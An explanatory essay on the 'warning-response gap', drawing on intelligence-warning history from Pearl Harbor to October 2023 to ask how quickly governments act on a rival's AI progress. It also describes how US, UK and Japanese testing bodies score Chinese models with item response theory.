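# The warning-response gap: how long governments take to act on a rival's gains in AI

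## What the warning-response gap is and why it matters for AI

The warning-response gap is the time between when a government receives credible evidence of a threat and when its response first has a real effect. If the government never responds, the gap stays open. In AI, the threat is usually a rival's progress, and the evidence can arrive quickly. On 16 July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released a model called Kimi K3. Two government testing bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested its hacking ability. Their joint preliminary assessment, published a week later on 23 July, placed Kimi K3 well below the best American models (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). If the result had called for new defence money, the Pentagon's ordinary budget process would have taken well over a year to provide it.

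The idea comes from research on preventing wars. In *The Warning-Response Problem and Missed Opportunities in Preventive Diplomacy*, George and Holl (1997) began from a point on which specialists agree, that nobody can head off a slowly developing crisis without early notice of it. But early notice often leads to no action. Much of the later literature blamed a lack of political will. In *How to warn*, Meyer and Otto (2016) objected that this literature took the warnings themselves for granted and blurred the line between a sign of trouble and an actual warning. That distinction affects how to measure the gap. A patent, a rumour or a striking research paper is a sign, and measuring from there makes almost every government look slow. It makes more sense to measure from when somebody gives the government evidence good enough to act on.

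### Kinds of warning and kinds of failure

Intelligence scholars distinguish strategic warning from tactical warning. *Contemporary Intelligence Warning Cases* (Proctor, 2025), a review in the CIA's journal, explains the terms as used in a collection of 16 case studies published in 2024 by Bjørn Grønning and Stig Stenslie of the Norwegian Intelligence School. Strategic warning is early, general notice that a threat is growing, usually without a date or place, and leaders often find it hard to act on. Tactical warning is specific notice of what is about to happen, when and where. An estimate that Chinese laboratories will match American ones within two years would be strategic warning. The July assessment worked partly as tactical warning. Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3's weights, the numbers needed to run the model, by 27 July, so network defenders had up to four days' notice.

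Proctor (2024), in *The Warning Renaissance*, a study for the US National Intelligence University, would drop both terms. Proctor traces them to the Cold War problem of a sudden Soviet attack, when tactical warning could mean that the missiles were already in the air. Some writers now sort warnings by time, others by how specific they are or by the rank of the person who receives them. For AI, sorting them by specificity works well enough, since there is seldom an attack date to count back from.

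Grønning and Stenslie also split failures by who fails. In a Type A failure, intelligence does not detect or report the threat. In a Type B failure, intelligence reports the threat but policymakers do not act. The distinction is less clear when a warning is delivered but does not persuade. Henry Kissinger reportedly told intelligence officers that they had warned him but not convinced him. According to Proctor, the dominant view among scholars is that a warning that persuades nobody has not succeeded, though Grønning and Stenslie think the duty to persuade has limits. Type B failures can also be hard to identify. Under the US Defense Department's warning handbook, a warning is successful if it enables a decision, including a decision to do nothing. A government that weighs the evidence and sensibly declines to act has therefore not failed in the same way as one that never read the report,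 but the two can look identical from outside.

Strategic warning can be useful even when it is vague. In one of the book's cases, a Russia-connected buyer tried to acquire the Norwegian engine maker Bergen Engines. Earlier general warnings about hostile acquisitions had led to a legal framework, so the authorities had a law to use when the specific warning came. The editors' rule is that "strategic warning requires strategic response", which here means writing the law before anyone knows which company it will apply to.

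### An attack has a date; a rival's gains do not

Most of this scholarship concerns attacks, which settle whether the threat was real. Proctor calls the moment when a threat becomes fact its "terminal point." Leaders have less time to choose as that point approaches, but warnings that come early enough to leave plenty of choice are also the most ambiguous and the least likely to prompt action.

A rival's gains in AI build up model by model. Usually no single event marks the point at which the rival has caught up, so the early ambiguity is never settled as it would be if troops crossed a border. Delay is easy because a government can always respond later, by spending more or tightening its rules next year. Each month of waiting does a little harm, no deadline forces a decision, and officials get used to a warning that returns with every new model. This gradual progress also makes Type B failure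 hard to prove afterwards, because there is no disaster from which an inquiry could work backwards.

The distinction isn't absolute, because a gain in capability can have a definite date. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, at least five years earlier than US intelligence had expected. Still, the test was not an attack, and the United States had time to respond, in part by developing thermonuclear weapons.

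That example comes from *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise*, a paper by Langan Riekhof and Lin (2026) for the Hoover Institution at Stanford. They call a technological development a strategic surprise if it unexpectedly overturns the main assumptions behind plans and changes a strategically important field, so that it comes to "require a major response". It must also surprise a decision-maker responsible for the relevant policy. They therefore count the release of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 in January 2025 as a strategic surprise, even though it did not shock most AI researchers.

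The definition counts a surprise as strategic only if it requires a major response, and Langan Riekhof and Lin concede that policymakers' own reactions therefore partly determine which surprises count. On a literal reading, a government could make a serious advance unimportant by ignoring it. The definition is more useful if "require" means that a major response is needed, whether or not the government makes one. The warning-response gap is widest when a response is needed and none comes.

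### The delay as a sum

It helps to break the whole delay, from the rival's advance to a working reply, into six steps:

total delay = detection + assessment + acceptance + decision + money or rules + delivery

| Step | Begins when | Ends when | Part of the gap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | the rival makes the advance | government analysts or testers notice it | No |
| Assessment | they notice it | they report how large it is | No |
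| Acceptance | decision-makers receive the report | they believe it calls for an answer | Yes |
| Decision | they believe it | they choose a reply | Yes |
| Money or rules | they choose a reply | funds are available or a rule is in force | Yes |
| Delivery | funds or rules are in place | the reply first has a real effect | Yes |

Proctor describes a similar picture that the CIA has used, a "fragile chain of warning" that runs from the first signals through analysis to the leaders' decision and fails if any link breaks. The sum also includes the reply itself, and it counts time as well as breaks. If a step never finishes, the total is infinite, which means there is no reply.

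The last four terms make up the gap. Type A failures happen in detection and assessment, and Type B failures mostly in acceptance and decision. Neither label fits the remaining two steps very well. By then, intelligence agencies have given a warning and leaders have believed it and chosen a response, but nothing changes for a year or more because the money has not arrived or the rule is still in draft. Looking only for analysts who missed the signs or politicians who resisted the warning leaves out that part of the delay.

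Adding up the time each step takes gives the right total only if each step waits for the one before, and some don't have to. Suppose, with invented figures, that detection and assessment take a month each, acceptance and decision take three months each, getting the money takes twelve, and delivery takes six. That makes 26 months, 24 of them in the gap. If officials prepare the budget request while their leaders are still arguing, six of the twelve months for money overlap with the argument, and the total falls to 20. Cutting the assessment from a month to a week would save about three weeks. Other steps can't easily overlap. A ministry can't enforce a rule it hasn't issued, and a contractor will rarely start work before there is a contract.

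The steps also affect one another. A hurried assessment shortens one step but may lengthen the next, because leaders are more likely to doubt a thin report. They may ask for more evidence, and the analysts then have to repeat the assessment.

### What a reply can consist of

How long the last two steps take depends greatly on the kind of response. A government can build more itself by funding research, computing power or military systems. This depends on the budget, and new chip plants and data centres also take time to construct. It can deny inputs to the rival, mainly through export controls, which require a licence to sell listed goods abroad (here AI chips and the tools for making them). These controls need little new money, but they may not affect a rival with a stockpile for some time. It can defend, for instance by patching software that a new model could be used to attack, and some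 of that work can start within days of a tactical warning. Or it can negotiate, which costs little, but the timetable then also depends on the other side.

The gap closes only at delivery, when a government's response changes what the country can do. Announcements and new institutions come earlier. The United States created the Advanced Research Projects Agency in 1958, the year after the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite. That was fast for a government, but founding an agency belongs to the money-or-rules step, and delivery depends on the agency's later work.

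### Why months matter

A delay of a year and a half matters more because AI is changing quickly. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, times human experts on a set of tasks and then gives AI agents the same tasks. According to The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), the length of task that agents could complete reliably had doubled about every seven months over several years, but by April 2026 it was doubling every three to four months. Over 18 months, task length would grow about 6-fold at the older rate, about 23-fold if it doubled every four months, and 64-fold if it doubled every three. Officials who design a response around current models will therefore deliver it when agents can complete much longer tasks.

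In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the company's record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, after the first stage of training, so lower is better. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after a break in February 2026, roughly seven times faster.

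The sevenfold speedup is in pretraining loss and doesn't show that AI in general is improving seven times faster. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models skills such as writing code and solving scientific problems. The measure barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, according to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), although OpenAI's models improved a great deal by other means over those nearly three years. *gw's Shortform* (2026), by the LessWrong user gw, suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then got the overdue gains all at once. The speedup also does not appear in two broader indexes of capability, ECI and MCI, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open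 AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR's tentative explanation for this discrepancy is that models differ in how well they use longer outputs.

For planning, it is probably better to assume that AI capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025. That is the central result of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), as reported in Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR had unusually deep access to Anthropic, but outsiders can check only part of its reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also found a speed-up, although one of its four measures showed none. It dates the change to the arrival of reasoning models,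 which work through a problem at length before answering.

Faster AI progress could lengthen the time governments need to assess a rival's gains, and it shortens the time in which a response is useful. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, find that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure, which could slow assessment. Export controls meant to keep a particular ability from a rival have to take effect before the rival reaches it anyway, so the time available is roughly the capability lag, which is how many months earlier the leader had a model as good as the follower's best one today. That lag can shrink. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, reports a UK AISI finding that openly downloadable models moved closer to the best closed ones in hacking skills during 2026.

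The assumption that a government can always respond later may also become less reliable. METR estimates that most of the acceleration at Anthropic probably comes from AI doing AI research. If that continues, a country with better models will also improve them faster, and a rival that waits a year to respond will have more than a year's progress to make up.

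## Why governments that were warned are still surprised

Most of what scholars know about how leaders receive warnings comes from surprise attacks, above all Pearl Harbor. In *Pearl Harbor* (1962), Roberta Wohlstetter, a historian at the research organisation RAND, asked why the Japanese attack of December 1941 surprised a government that had so many signs of it. She found the signs scattered among several agencies and mixed with "noise", meaning reports that pointed somewhere else, such as a Japanese advance southward or into Siberia. Bureaucracy delayed some of the signs, secrecy rules held back others, and nobody at the centre put them together.

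*The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* (Copple, 2024) describes how US forces handled the warnings before Pearl Harbor. On 27 November 1941 the Navy warned its commanders of a "sudden aggressive move in any direction", but its analysts in Hawaii expected Japan to attack Malaya. The Navy did not give Army intelligence in Hawaii this warning or the news that Japanese diplomats were burning their codes. On the morning of the attack, Army radar picked up the approaching aircraft about an hour before they arrived, but the duty officer took them for American bombers. Almost a year earlier, the admiral commanding naval forces in Hawaii had written that Japan's first blow would probably be an air strike on Pearl Harbor.

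In his foreword to Wohlstetter's book, the economist Thomas Schelling listed causes of surprise other than failure to sort signals, including "straightforward procrastination" and decisions that drag on because officials disagree (reproduced in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise*, 2018). People also tend to wait until they are sure it is time to act, and by then it is usually too late.

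In *Surprise Attack*, the political scientist Richard Betts (1982) examined the German offensives of the Second World War, Pearl Harbor, the Korean War and three Arab-Israeli conflicts. He argued that these attacks succeeded because political leaders did not believe the warnings, and only rarely because intelligence services failed to give them. If Wohlstetter's noise is the main problem, a government should spend on collecting and sorting information, but if Betts is right, better analysis will do little for a leader who already has the report and doesn't believe it.

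### Why leaders disbelieve or wait

People interpret new evidence according to what they already expect, so a government can take a danger seriously and still prepare for the wrong version of it. Ikani (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, gives the example of British pandemic planning. The government's 2018 risk assessment scored the impact of an influenza pandemic at five out of five, and that of a newly identified infectious disease at only three. Planners relied on an influenza strategy from 2011. COVID-19 spread more easily than flu through people without symptoms, and doctors had no antiviral drugs they could adapt to treat it.

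False alarms make governments less alert to later warnings. Before Pearl Harbor, according to History News Network's *Roberta Wohlstetter*, earlier signs of an imminent attack had come to nothing and lowered America's guard. A successful warning can also look like a false alarm. If the defender mobilises and the attacker therefore calls off the attack, the warning appears to have been wrong, and the person who gave it loses credibility.

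Governments also have to commit substantial resources to act on a warning before they know whether it is right. In The Cipher Brief's *Why Correct Intelligence Often Fails*, a former US intelligence officer argues that a leader who acts on a warning that proves wrong faces visible, personal consequences, while one who ignores a warning that proves right shares the blame with predecessors, colleagues and the institution. The officer adds that in most governments no named official is responsible for turning a warning into preventive action. That would explain some delay even among people who believe the warning.

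Leaders may also fear that preparing for an attack will bring it on. Stalin had abundant warning of the German invasion of June 1941 but, as Betts recounts, thought he could prevent it by avoiding "provocative" defensive measures.

Finally, a warning can threaten a policy that leaders are committed to. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US administration had made missile defence the centrepiece of its security policy and paid less attention to warnings about terrorists. Ikani writes that Italy, Germany, Greece and Cyprus long resisted warnings about Russia's intentions in Ukraine because of their strong economic ties with the country, especially in energy. Leaders who want to protect a policy can ask for another assessment, which puts off the choice without denying the evidence.

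A leader who hesitates has usually faced a burdensome response, a few earlier false alarms and a threat to some policy, so historians can rarely tell which of the explanations on this list mattered. The cases are more useful for showing where in the chain the disbelief arose.

### Israel in October 1973

Israel counted on 48 hours of clear warning before any Egyptian attack, enough time to call up its reserves and move them to the border. It had plenty of evidence. According to Copple, Egypt had been building up its forces since late 1972 with Soviet fighter aircraft, anti-aircraft missiles and anti-tank missiles. About a week before the war, Egypt announced that it was mobilising four divisions of reservists for an exercise near the Suez Canal. But it had held such exercises every year since the late 1960s so that Israeli analysts would get used to them, and on 4 October it publicly announced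 that it had released 20,000 reservists.

In 1973 the head of Israeli military intelligence, Eli Zeira, was watching Egypt's airfields because Egyptian doctrine called for a war to open with a bombing campaign. He thought the Egyptian air force could not manage one before the winter. Israeli analysts also worked from an informal checklist they called "the Concept", which held that Egypt would not attack without long-range strike aircraft and enough Scud missiles to deter a deep counterattack. But Egypt had dropped the opening air campaign and planned to cross the Suez Canal with ground forces instead. On 5 October, senior Israeli commanders recognised what was happening. They called up part of the reserves the next morning, the day the war began.

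Copple blames the failure mostly on Israeli intelligence, which watched the wrong indicators and misread what it saw. Ikani, drawing on the historian Michael Handel, stresses that Israeli decision-makers did receive warning but were reluctant to mobilise, because mobilising would hurt the economy and might encourage Egypt and Syria to prepare for war. The two accounts are compatible, since a leader who fears the consequences of mobilising will find it easy to trust an intelligence chief who sees no need for it. But the case supports Betts less clearly than it would if leaders had simply ignored warnings, because they had a professional opinion to support their disbelief.

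### Ukraine in February 2022

American and British intelligence services warned their governments of a Russian invasion about three months ahead. Russian forces were massing near the border, and on 19 February, days before the invasion, field hospitals set up there gave tactical warning. The US government declassified much of what it knew, and the director of the CIA flew to Moscow to deliver the warning in person.

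Washington believed the warning, while Paris and Berlin did not. The head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv when the invasion began and had a long journey out by land. Ikani traces much of this disbelief to earlier American failures, mainly the intelligence on Iraq two decades before, but also the US surprise at the fall of Kabul in 2021. A French insider said that American intelligence was considered "prone to political manipulation". The episode is close to a controlled comparison because several governments heard much the same warning at the same time, although the allies may not have seen everything that Washington had. How they judged the warning depended heavily on how much they trusted the source.

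Even governments that believed the warning did not respond fully before the invasion. The Cipher Brief points out that they had planned sanctions but imposed the most consequential ones only after Russian troops crossed the border, and that weapons deliveries to Ukraine also grew substantially only then. The author was leading a corporate intelligence team, and that company moved its people in time. The company had a somewhat easier task, because relocating staff is cheap and needs no allies. Governments also had an argument for holding sanctions back, since they cannot threaten a penalty they have already imposed. Itai Shapira, a reserve colonel in Israeli intelligence writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, notes that Ukraine's resilience surprised the United States as well as Russia, and a government that expects its partner to collapse has less reason to arm it early.

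### Israel on 7 October 2023

Fifty years after the 1973 war, Hamas launched a surprise attack on Israel from Gaza, killing about 1,200 people and taking more than 250 hostages. James Wirtz, a scholar of intelligence, reviews the reported warning signs in Military Strategy Magazine but notes that a full record is years away. Israeli intelligence reportedly had a copy of the invasion plan, code-named Jericho Wall, at least a year earlier. In July 2023 an analyst reported that Hamas was training to carry out at least part of the plan, and intelligence officers in the units along the border received the report. Soldiers monitoring the fence repeatedly reported that Hamas was studying the fortifications and rehearsing how to breach them. Senior officers attributed the unusual activity to ordinary terrorism.

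Almost everyone who handled these reports accepted them as accurate but judged the plan beyond Hamas's ability. Days before the attack, Israeli intelligence estimated that Hamas could breach the barrier in no more than a few places. Hamas breached it in about thirty, with roughly 4,000 raiders. The army apparently had no plan for defending against a large-scale surprise attack. Hamas added to the surprise by saying, on channels it knew Israel was monitoring, that it had decided not to renew the fighting, and by confining the real planning to couriers and secure landlines.

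Wirtz explains the dismissal with Handel's risk paradox, which holds that the more reckless an operation looks, the less the victim expects it, and so the safer it becomes for the attacker. Israeli officers correctly judged that Hamas could not fight its way past an alert army, but they did not consider what Hamas could do if the army was not ready.

It isn't clear whether Israel's civilian leaders ever saw the Jericho Wall plan. If they didn't, the people whose disbelief mattered were officers and analysts, several levels below the political leaders Betts concentrated on. The case also casts doubt on remedies. After 1973 an official inquiry, the Agranat Commission, recommended more room for dissenting opinions in Israeli intelligence, but Copple finds the same institutional faults at work again in 2023.

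### Warning as persuasion

If belief depends on trust and on what the listener already thinks, then a warning is an attempt to persuade. Meyer, Otto and colleagues (2010) proposed this view in *Recasting the Warning-Response Problem*. A later book developed the idea, and in its opening chapter, *Conflict Warnings as Persuasion Attempts*, Meyer, De Franco and Otto (2019) ask when a warning leads policymakers to pay more attention, change their attitudes and mobilise for action. These effects are worth separating because a minister can read a report carefully, agree with it and still do nothing.

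This approach shifts some responsibility back to the people who warn. PeaceLab's *Warning About Conflicts and Pandemics* (2020) urges readers not to blame decision-makers alone, because expert warners "also need to do better". Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014 shows the difficulty they face. The EU's delegation in Moscow had raised the possibility in October 2013, and its consulate in Crimea reported troop movements early in 2014. The Polish and Swedish foreign ministers, Radosław Sikorski and Carl Bildt, repeatedly warned their EU colleagues about Russia over a period of months. But their colleagues had long regarded both men as hawks on Russia and discounted what they said. They might have taken the same warnings more seriously from a minister known for sympathy with Moscow.

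Ikani notes that analysts who want to convince policymakers may simplify their findings. Leaving out their doubts makes a warning more likely to succeed, but if it turns out wrong, policymakers will distrust the next one, as officials in Paris distrusted American intelligence in 2022. Advice to warn more persuasively is therefore sound only if it means choosing a credible messenger and spelling out what the listener could do, without changing the stated level of confidence.

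### Was the warning really there?

In 1987 Ariel Levite rejected the premise of the argument from disbelief. He argued that the victims of surprise had often lacked the information they needed, so their leaders had little to disbelieve. Betts's *Surprise, Scholasticism, and Strategy* (1989) was part of the exchange that followed. Pearl Harbor supports Levite's objection. Commanders in Hawaii were warned of a move "in any direction" but were not told to look for aircraft carriers, and their own analysts were pointing to Malaya. Evidence that seems unmistakable to a historian who knows the outcome may have pointed to only one possibility among many at the time.

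In *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013), Erik Dahl, a former naval intelligence officer, examines successes as well as failures. He compares Pearl Harbor with the Battle of Midway six months later, when the US Navy surprised the Japanese fleet. He concludes that preventing a surprise attack requires both precise, tactical intelligence and decision-makers who are willing to believe a warning and act on it. Imagination and cleverer analysis matter less than most inquiries suppose.

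The balance between the two conditions varies with the type of attack. In a review of the book for *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, Jamie Sculerati explains that Dahl finds the main difficulty with conventional military attacks is getting commanders to accept the intelligence, while with terrorist attacks the lack of specific information matters about as much. Sculerati suspects that this partly reflects who receives the reports. Military commanders are used to acting on incomplete information, but law enforcement officials, who are building a case for court, tend to set ambiguous reports aside. If so, receptivity depends on an official's job as well as on personality or politics.

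Dahl finds that broad strategic warnings do little to prompt action. Dahl (2020), in *Warnings Unheeded, Again*, notes that in January 2019 the US Director of National Intelligence told Congress that the country remained vulnerable to a large outbreak of contagious disease. The same testimony warned of growing cyber threats, weapons of mass destruction and environmental change. A leader who hears all of that still doesn't know what specific action to take. The 16 recent cases that Grønning and Stenslie collected generally support Dahl, according to Proctor, and none contradicts him. The main qualification is the attempted sale of Bergen Engines, where the authorities used a law that earlier general warnings had led to.

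Copple accepts that vague warnings usually fail to prompt action but draws a lesson nearly opposite to Dahl's. Copple once watched US officers argue for more than 90 minutes about what would count as "unambiguous warning" of a war, and they ended further apart than they began. Copple wants military plans to start from ambiguous warning, judged by a rival's posture and readiness, because waiting for certainty will often take too long. Whether to follow Dahl or Copple depends on how long the response takes. A government can wait for precise intelligence if it can respond in hours, but usually not if it needs months.

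Some surprises also come from threats that nobody was looking for. Bar (2025), in *Intelligence and the Unknown Unknown*, separates "situational" surprises, where the victim knew of the threat but thought it improbable at the time, from "fundamental" ones, where the intelligence services were not considering the threat. Agencies collect information about dangers they already know, and that information then confirms their list of dangers. Disbelief explains little about fundamental surprises, because leaders had no warning to reject.

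The most serious problem is that scholars and inquiries mostly study disasters. In a podcast for the US Army War College's War Room, Betts himself discussed how successes, such as thwarted attacks, are far more numerous but attract less attention. Suppose, with invented figures, that a leader receives 50 warnings of attack in a decade and two prove true. A leader who ignored them all would be right 48 times out of 50. An inquiry after one of the two attacks would find the neglected report and blame the leader's disbelief. It would be unlikely to examine the 48 false warnings, which may have looked just as convincing at the time. Two missed attacks may still be far too many, but studying only those two cannot show whether the leader was foolish or was using a sensible rule that sometimes fails.

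A narrower version of Betts's thesis survives these objections. Warned governments do sometimes fail to act, and the French and German response in 2022 is hard to explain any other way. The literature doesn't yet show how often this happens compared with cases where the warning was missing, poor or heeded.

### Grading a warning by degrees

To avoid verdicts of plain success or failure, Ikani uses a typology that grades a warning separately on analysis (whether analysts understood the threat accurately and in time), process (whether the warning reached the right people) and politics (whether those people were receptive). Each gets one of five grades: full success, near success, moderate success/failure, significant failure or complete failure. A warning can succeed politically even if leaders reject it, provided they do so on its substance.

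| Case | Analysis | Process | Politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 in the United Kingdom | Significant failure | Complete failure | Significant failure |
| Russian interference in the 2016 US election | Full success | Significant failure | Moderate success/failure |
| EU before the annexation of Crimea, 2014 | Moderate success/failure | Near success | Significant failure |

The 2016 case shows why process deserves its own column. Dutch intelligence had broken into the network of a Russian hacking group and in 2015 told the US National Security Agency about it. That summer the warning reached the FBI, where the agent responsible was busy. In September the agent telephoned the Democratic National Committee, the hackers' target, and the operator put the call through to a general help desk. An employee who later took a call doubted that the caller was from the FBI and wrote a mild memo. The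 committee did not cooperate fully until June 2016, and WikiLeaks published 20,000 of its emails in July. In August the CIA told the White House that Putin had ordered the operation. The analysts had done their work about a year before the people who could act on it properly heard the result. Poor intelligence and leaders' disbelief do not explain most of that delay.

The grades are Ikani's own judgements, based on 23 public records and supporting material, and the three cases illustrate the method rather than test it. The scheme also covers little of what happens after leaders accept a warning. Ikani counts the US warning about Ukraine as a success because the administration received, understood and accepted it, even though the invasion went ahead. That standard is fair for studying intelligence, but it stops too early for measuring the warning-response gap, which lasts until a response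 has a real effect.

### From attacks to gains in capability

Of these findings, the one about fixed expectations probably applies best to a rival's gradual progress in AI. Zeira watched airfields because Egypt's last war had begun there. A government that judged a rival's AI mainly by how many advanced chips the rival could buy would be making a similar assumption, and would be slow to notice gains from more efficient training.

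Deception and the risk paradox matter less, at least for commercial models. An attacker hides its preparations, but a company releasing a model wants customers to know how good it is, and is more likely to exaggerate its abilities than to hide them. A military system, or a model kept inside a laboratory, would be closer to the older cases.

A warning of attack looks false once the expected date passes quietly, but testers can check a claim that a rival has caught up in AI by running the rival's model. A careful agency can therefore protect its reputation. Even accurate reports can make officials pay less attention, though, if one arrives with every new model.

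Mobilising an army disrupts the economy within days, but a response to AI progress can come in stages, and the first can be small. This makes it easier to respond but also easier to wait, so the procrastination Schelling described probably explains more of the delay than outright disbelief does. Schelling remarked that real life, unlike a film, has no music to announce the climax, and slow gains may never reach one.

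Dahl's finding is the most worrying one for AI because most warnings of slow gains are strategic warnings, which seldom lead anyone to act. They fit Proctor's (2024) category of "exploratory warning", which informs strategy, planning and the allocation of resources. Such a warning belongs in a budget discussion more than in an urgent call to a president. Good testing can make it more precise about what a rival's model can do today, but can't show when the rival will reach the next ability.

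Every warning also has a critical point after which it loses value, because defenders need time to prepare, as Wirtz observed in a study of the 1968 Tet Offensive that Ikani cites. For Israel in 1973, that point came about two days before the war. If a response to a rival's AI takes 18 months to work, the point comes 18 months before the rival gains the ability, when the evidence is still vague. A government that waits for the kind of precise warning that the successes Dahl describes depended on will then get it too late to use. For slow responses, it is therefore better to follow Copple's advice and plan on ambiguous evidence.

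## How government testers measure a rival's AI models and report the results

Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their best AI models, so a government tester can download one, give it the same problems as an American model and compare the scores. Testers can therefore assess these models unusually quickly and precisely, whereas Israeli analysts in 1973 had to guess what the Egyptian army could do. The method works only for models that the rival has chosen to release.

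### Who does the testing, and what they can see

In the United States, the work falls mainly to CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It began as the US AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it under the new name in June 2025, according to NIST. A month later, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan told CAISI to "conduct research and, as appropriate, publish evaluations" of frontier Chinese models for censorship and for agreement with Chinese Communist Party talking points. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the party, quotes this instruction in a letter to Lutnick. Most of what CAISI has reported since the plan came out, however, concerns what the models can do.

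UK AISI does similar work on a much larger budget. CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth as much, according to the Associated Press story *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (ABC News, 2026). Japan has a comparable body, the AI Safety Institute inside its Information-technology Promotion Agency. On 30 October 2026, the institute published an evaluation that found the Chinese model GLM-5.3 more than twice as capable as its predecessor at writing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The evaluation came 77 days after the model's release.

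American intelligence agencies have a separate, mostly secret channel for testing AI models. An executive order of 2 June 2026 told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the agency that protects civilian networks to build a classified process for measuring the hacking ability of advanced models (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). The NSA's director decides when to share the results with developers and researchers.

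American companies give CAISI access to some models before release. Google, Microsoft and xAI have agreed to supply versions with few or no guardrails, on terms like those OpenAI and Anthropic accepted in 2024, according to *US to evaluate upcoming models*. CAISI has no such access to Chinese companies' models, but it can run a model itself once the developer publishes the weights. When the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, CAISI ran the weights on its own cloud servers instead of using Z.ai's service, so the company could not watch the tests or substitute another version.

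Testers cannot measure a model that exists only inside a laboratory. Governments must rely on spies to learn about it, or on analysts who draw inferences from chip purchases, hiring and research papers. The lag CAISI reports therefore compares only the models each country has released. American companies also hold back stronger models than the ones they sell, so the gap between the laboratories could be larger or smaller than the published figure. CAISI also cannot start work on a report until the model is released, which may be months after the rival made the advance.

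### From test scores to a measure of ability

CAISI (2026) set out its method in an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published on 1 May 2026. It used nine benchmarks, or standard sets of problems, in five areas: hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI committed to the list beforehand so that it could not choose tests by their results. Two of the nine were held out, which means developers cannot look up the problems and train on them. One was PortBench, CAISI's own test of rewriting a program in another programming language. The other was a set of abstract puzzles from ARC-AGI-2 that only a few outside parties may have seen.

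The table gives some of the scores for V4 Pro, for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, as percentages of tasks solved.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 90 | 91 | 96 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 97 | 92 | 100 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 74 | 79 | 81 |
| PortBench (held out) | 44 | 60 | 78 |
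| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private (held out) | 46 | 63 | 79 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 32 | 46 | 71 |

A plain average would mislead, because a point gained on an easy test is worth less than a point on a hard one. CAISI instead borrows from item response theory, which psychologists developed for school and aptitude exams. The AI models are the students and the benchmark tasks are the exam questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

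p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

A model whose ability (θ) equals the task's difficulty (δ) has an even chance of solving it. CAISI looks for the values of θ and δ that best fit all the results at once, giving each of the five areas equal weight.

Under this formula, the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) are e^(θ − δ). If two models attempt the same task, dividing one model's odds by the other's cancels out δ and leaves e^(θ₁ − θ₂). The better model's odds are therefore higher by the same factor on every task, however hard.

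CAISI then sets the scale so that every 200 points roughly triples the odds of solving a given task. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260, each give or take 28. The gap of 460 points is 2.3 steps of 200, and 3 to the power 2.3 is about 12.5, so GPT-5.5's odds were 12 to 13 times V4 Pro's. CAISI's later reports state the scale as a tenfold increase for every 400 points, which would put GPT-5.5's odds at about 14 times V4 Pro's, a difference due only to rounding.

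GPT-5.5's twelvefold advantage in odds translates into a smaller advantage in tasks solved. GPT-5.5 succeeds about 58% of the time on tasks where V4 Pro succeeds 10% of the time, 93% where V4 Pro succeeds 50% of the time, and 99% where V4 Pro succeeds 90% of the time. On a benchmark split evenly between the 10% tasks and the 90% tasks, V4 Pro would score 50% and GPT-5.5 would score 79%. The odds calculated from those two averages differ by less than a factor of four. This is partly why the scores in the table look closer than one would expect from a 460-point gap.

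### From points to months

To turn points into a capability lag, CAISI plots each model's ability against its release date, draws a straight line through each country's frontier models and measures the gap in time between the two lines. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) defines a frontier model as one that beats every earlier release from its own country. A simpler check is to compare V4 Pro directly with GPT-5, which performed about as well and had come out roughly eight months earlier.

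DeepSeek's figures put V4 Pro level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only about two months old. CAISI scored Opus 4.6 at 999, which means its odds of solving a task are about three times V4 Pro's. Both sets of results can be accurate, and CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's reported score on GPQA-Diamond. V4 Pro matched Opus 4.6 on science and beat it on mathematics. It fell well behind on hacking and on the two held-out tests, none of which were in DeepSeek's report.

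One possible reason is that DeepSeek had tuned its model to well-known benchmarks, deliberately or not. That can't be the whole explanation, because the hacking benchmark is public too. DeepSeek also chose which results to report, and any company would rather publish the ones that favor its model.

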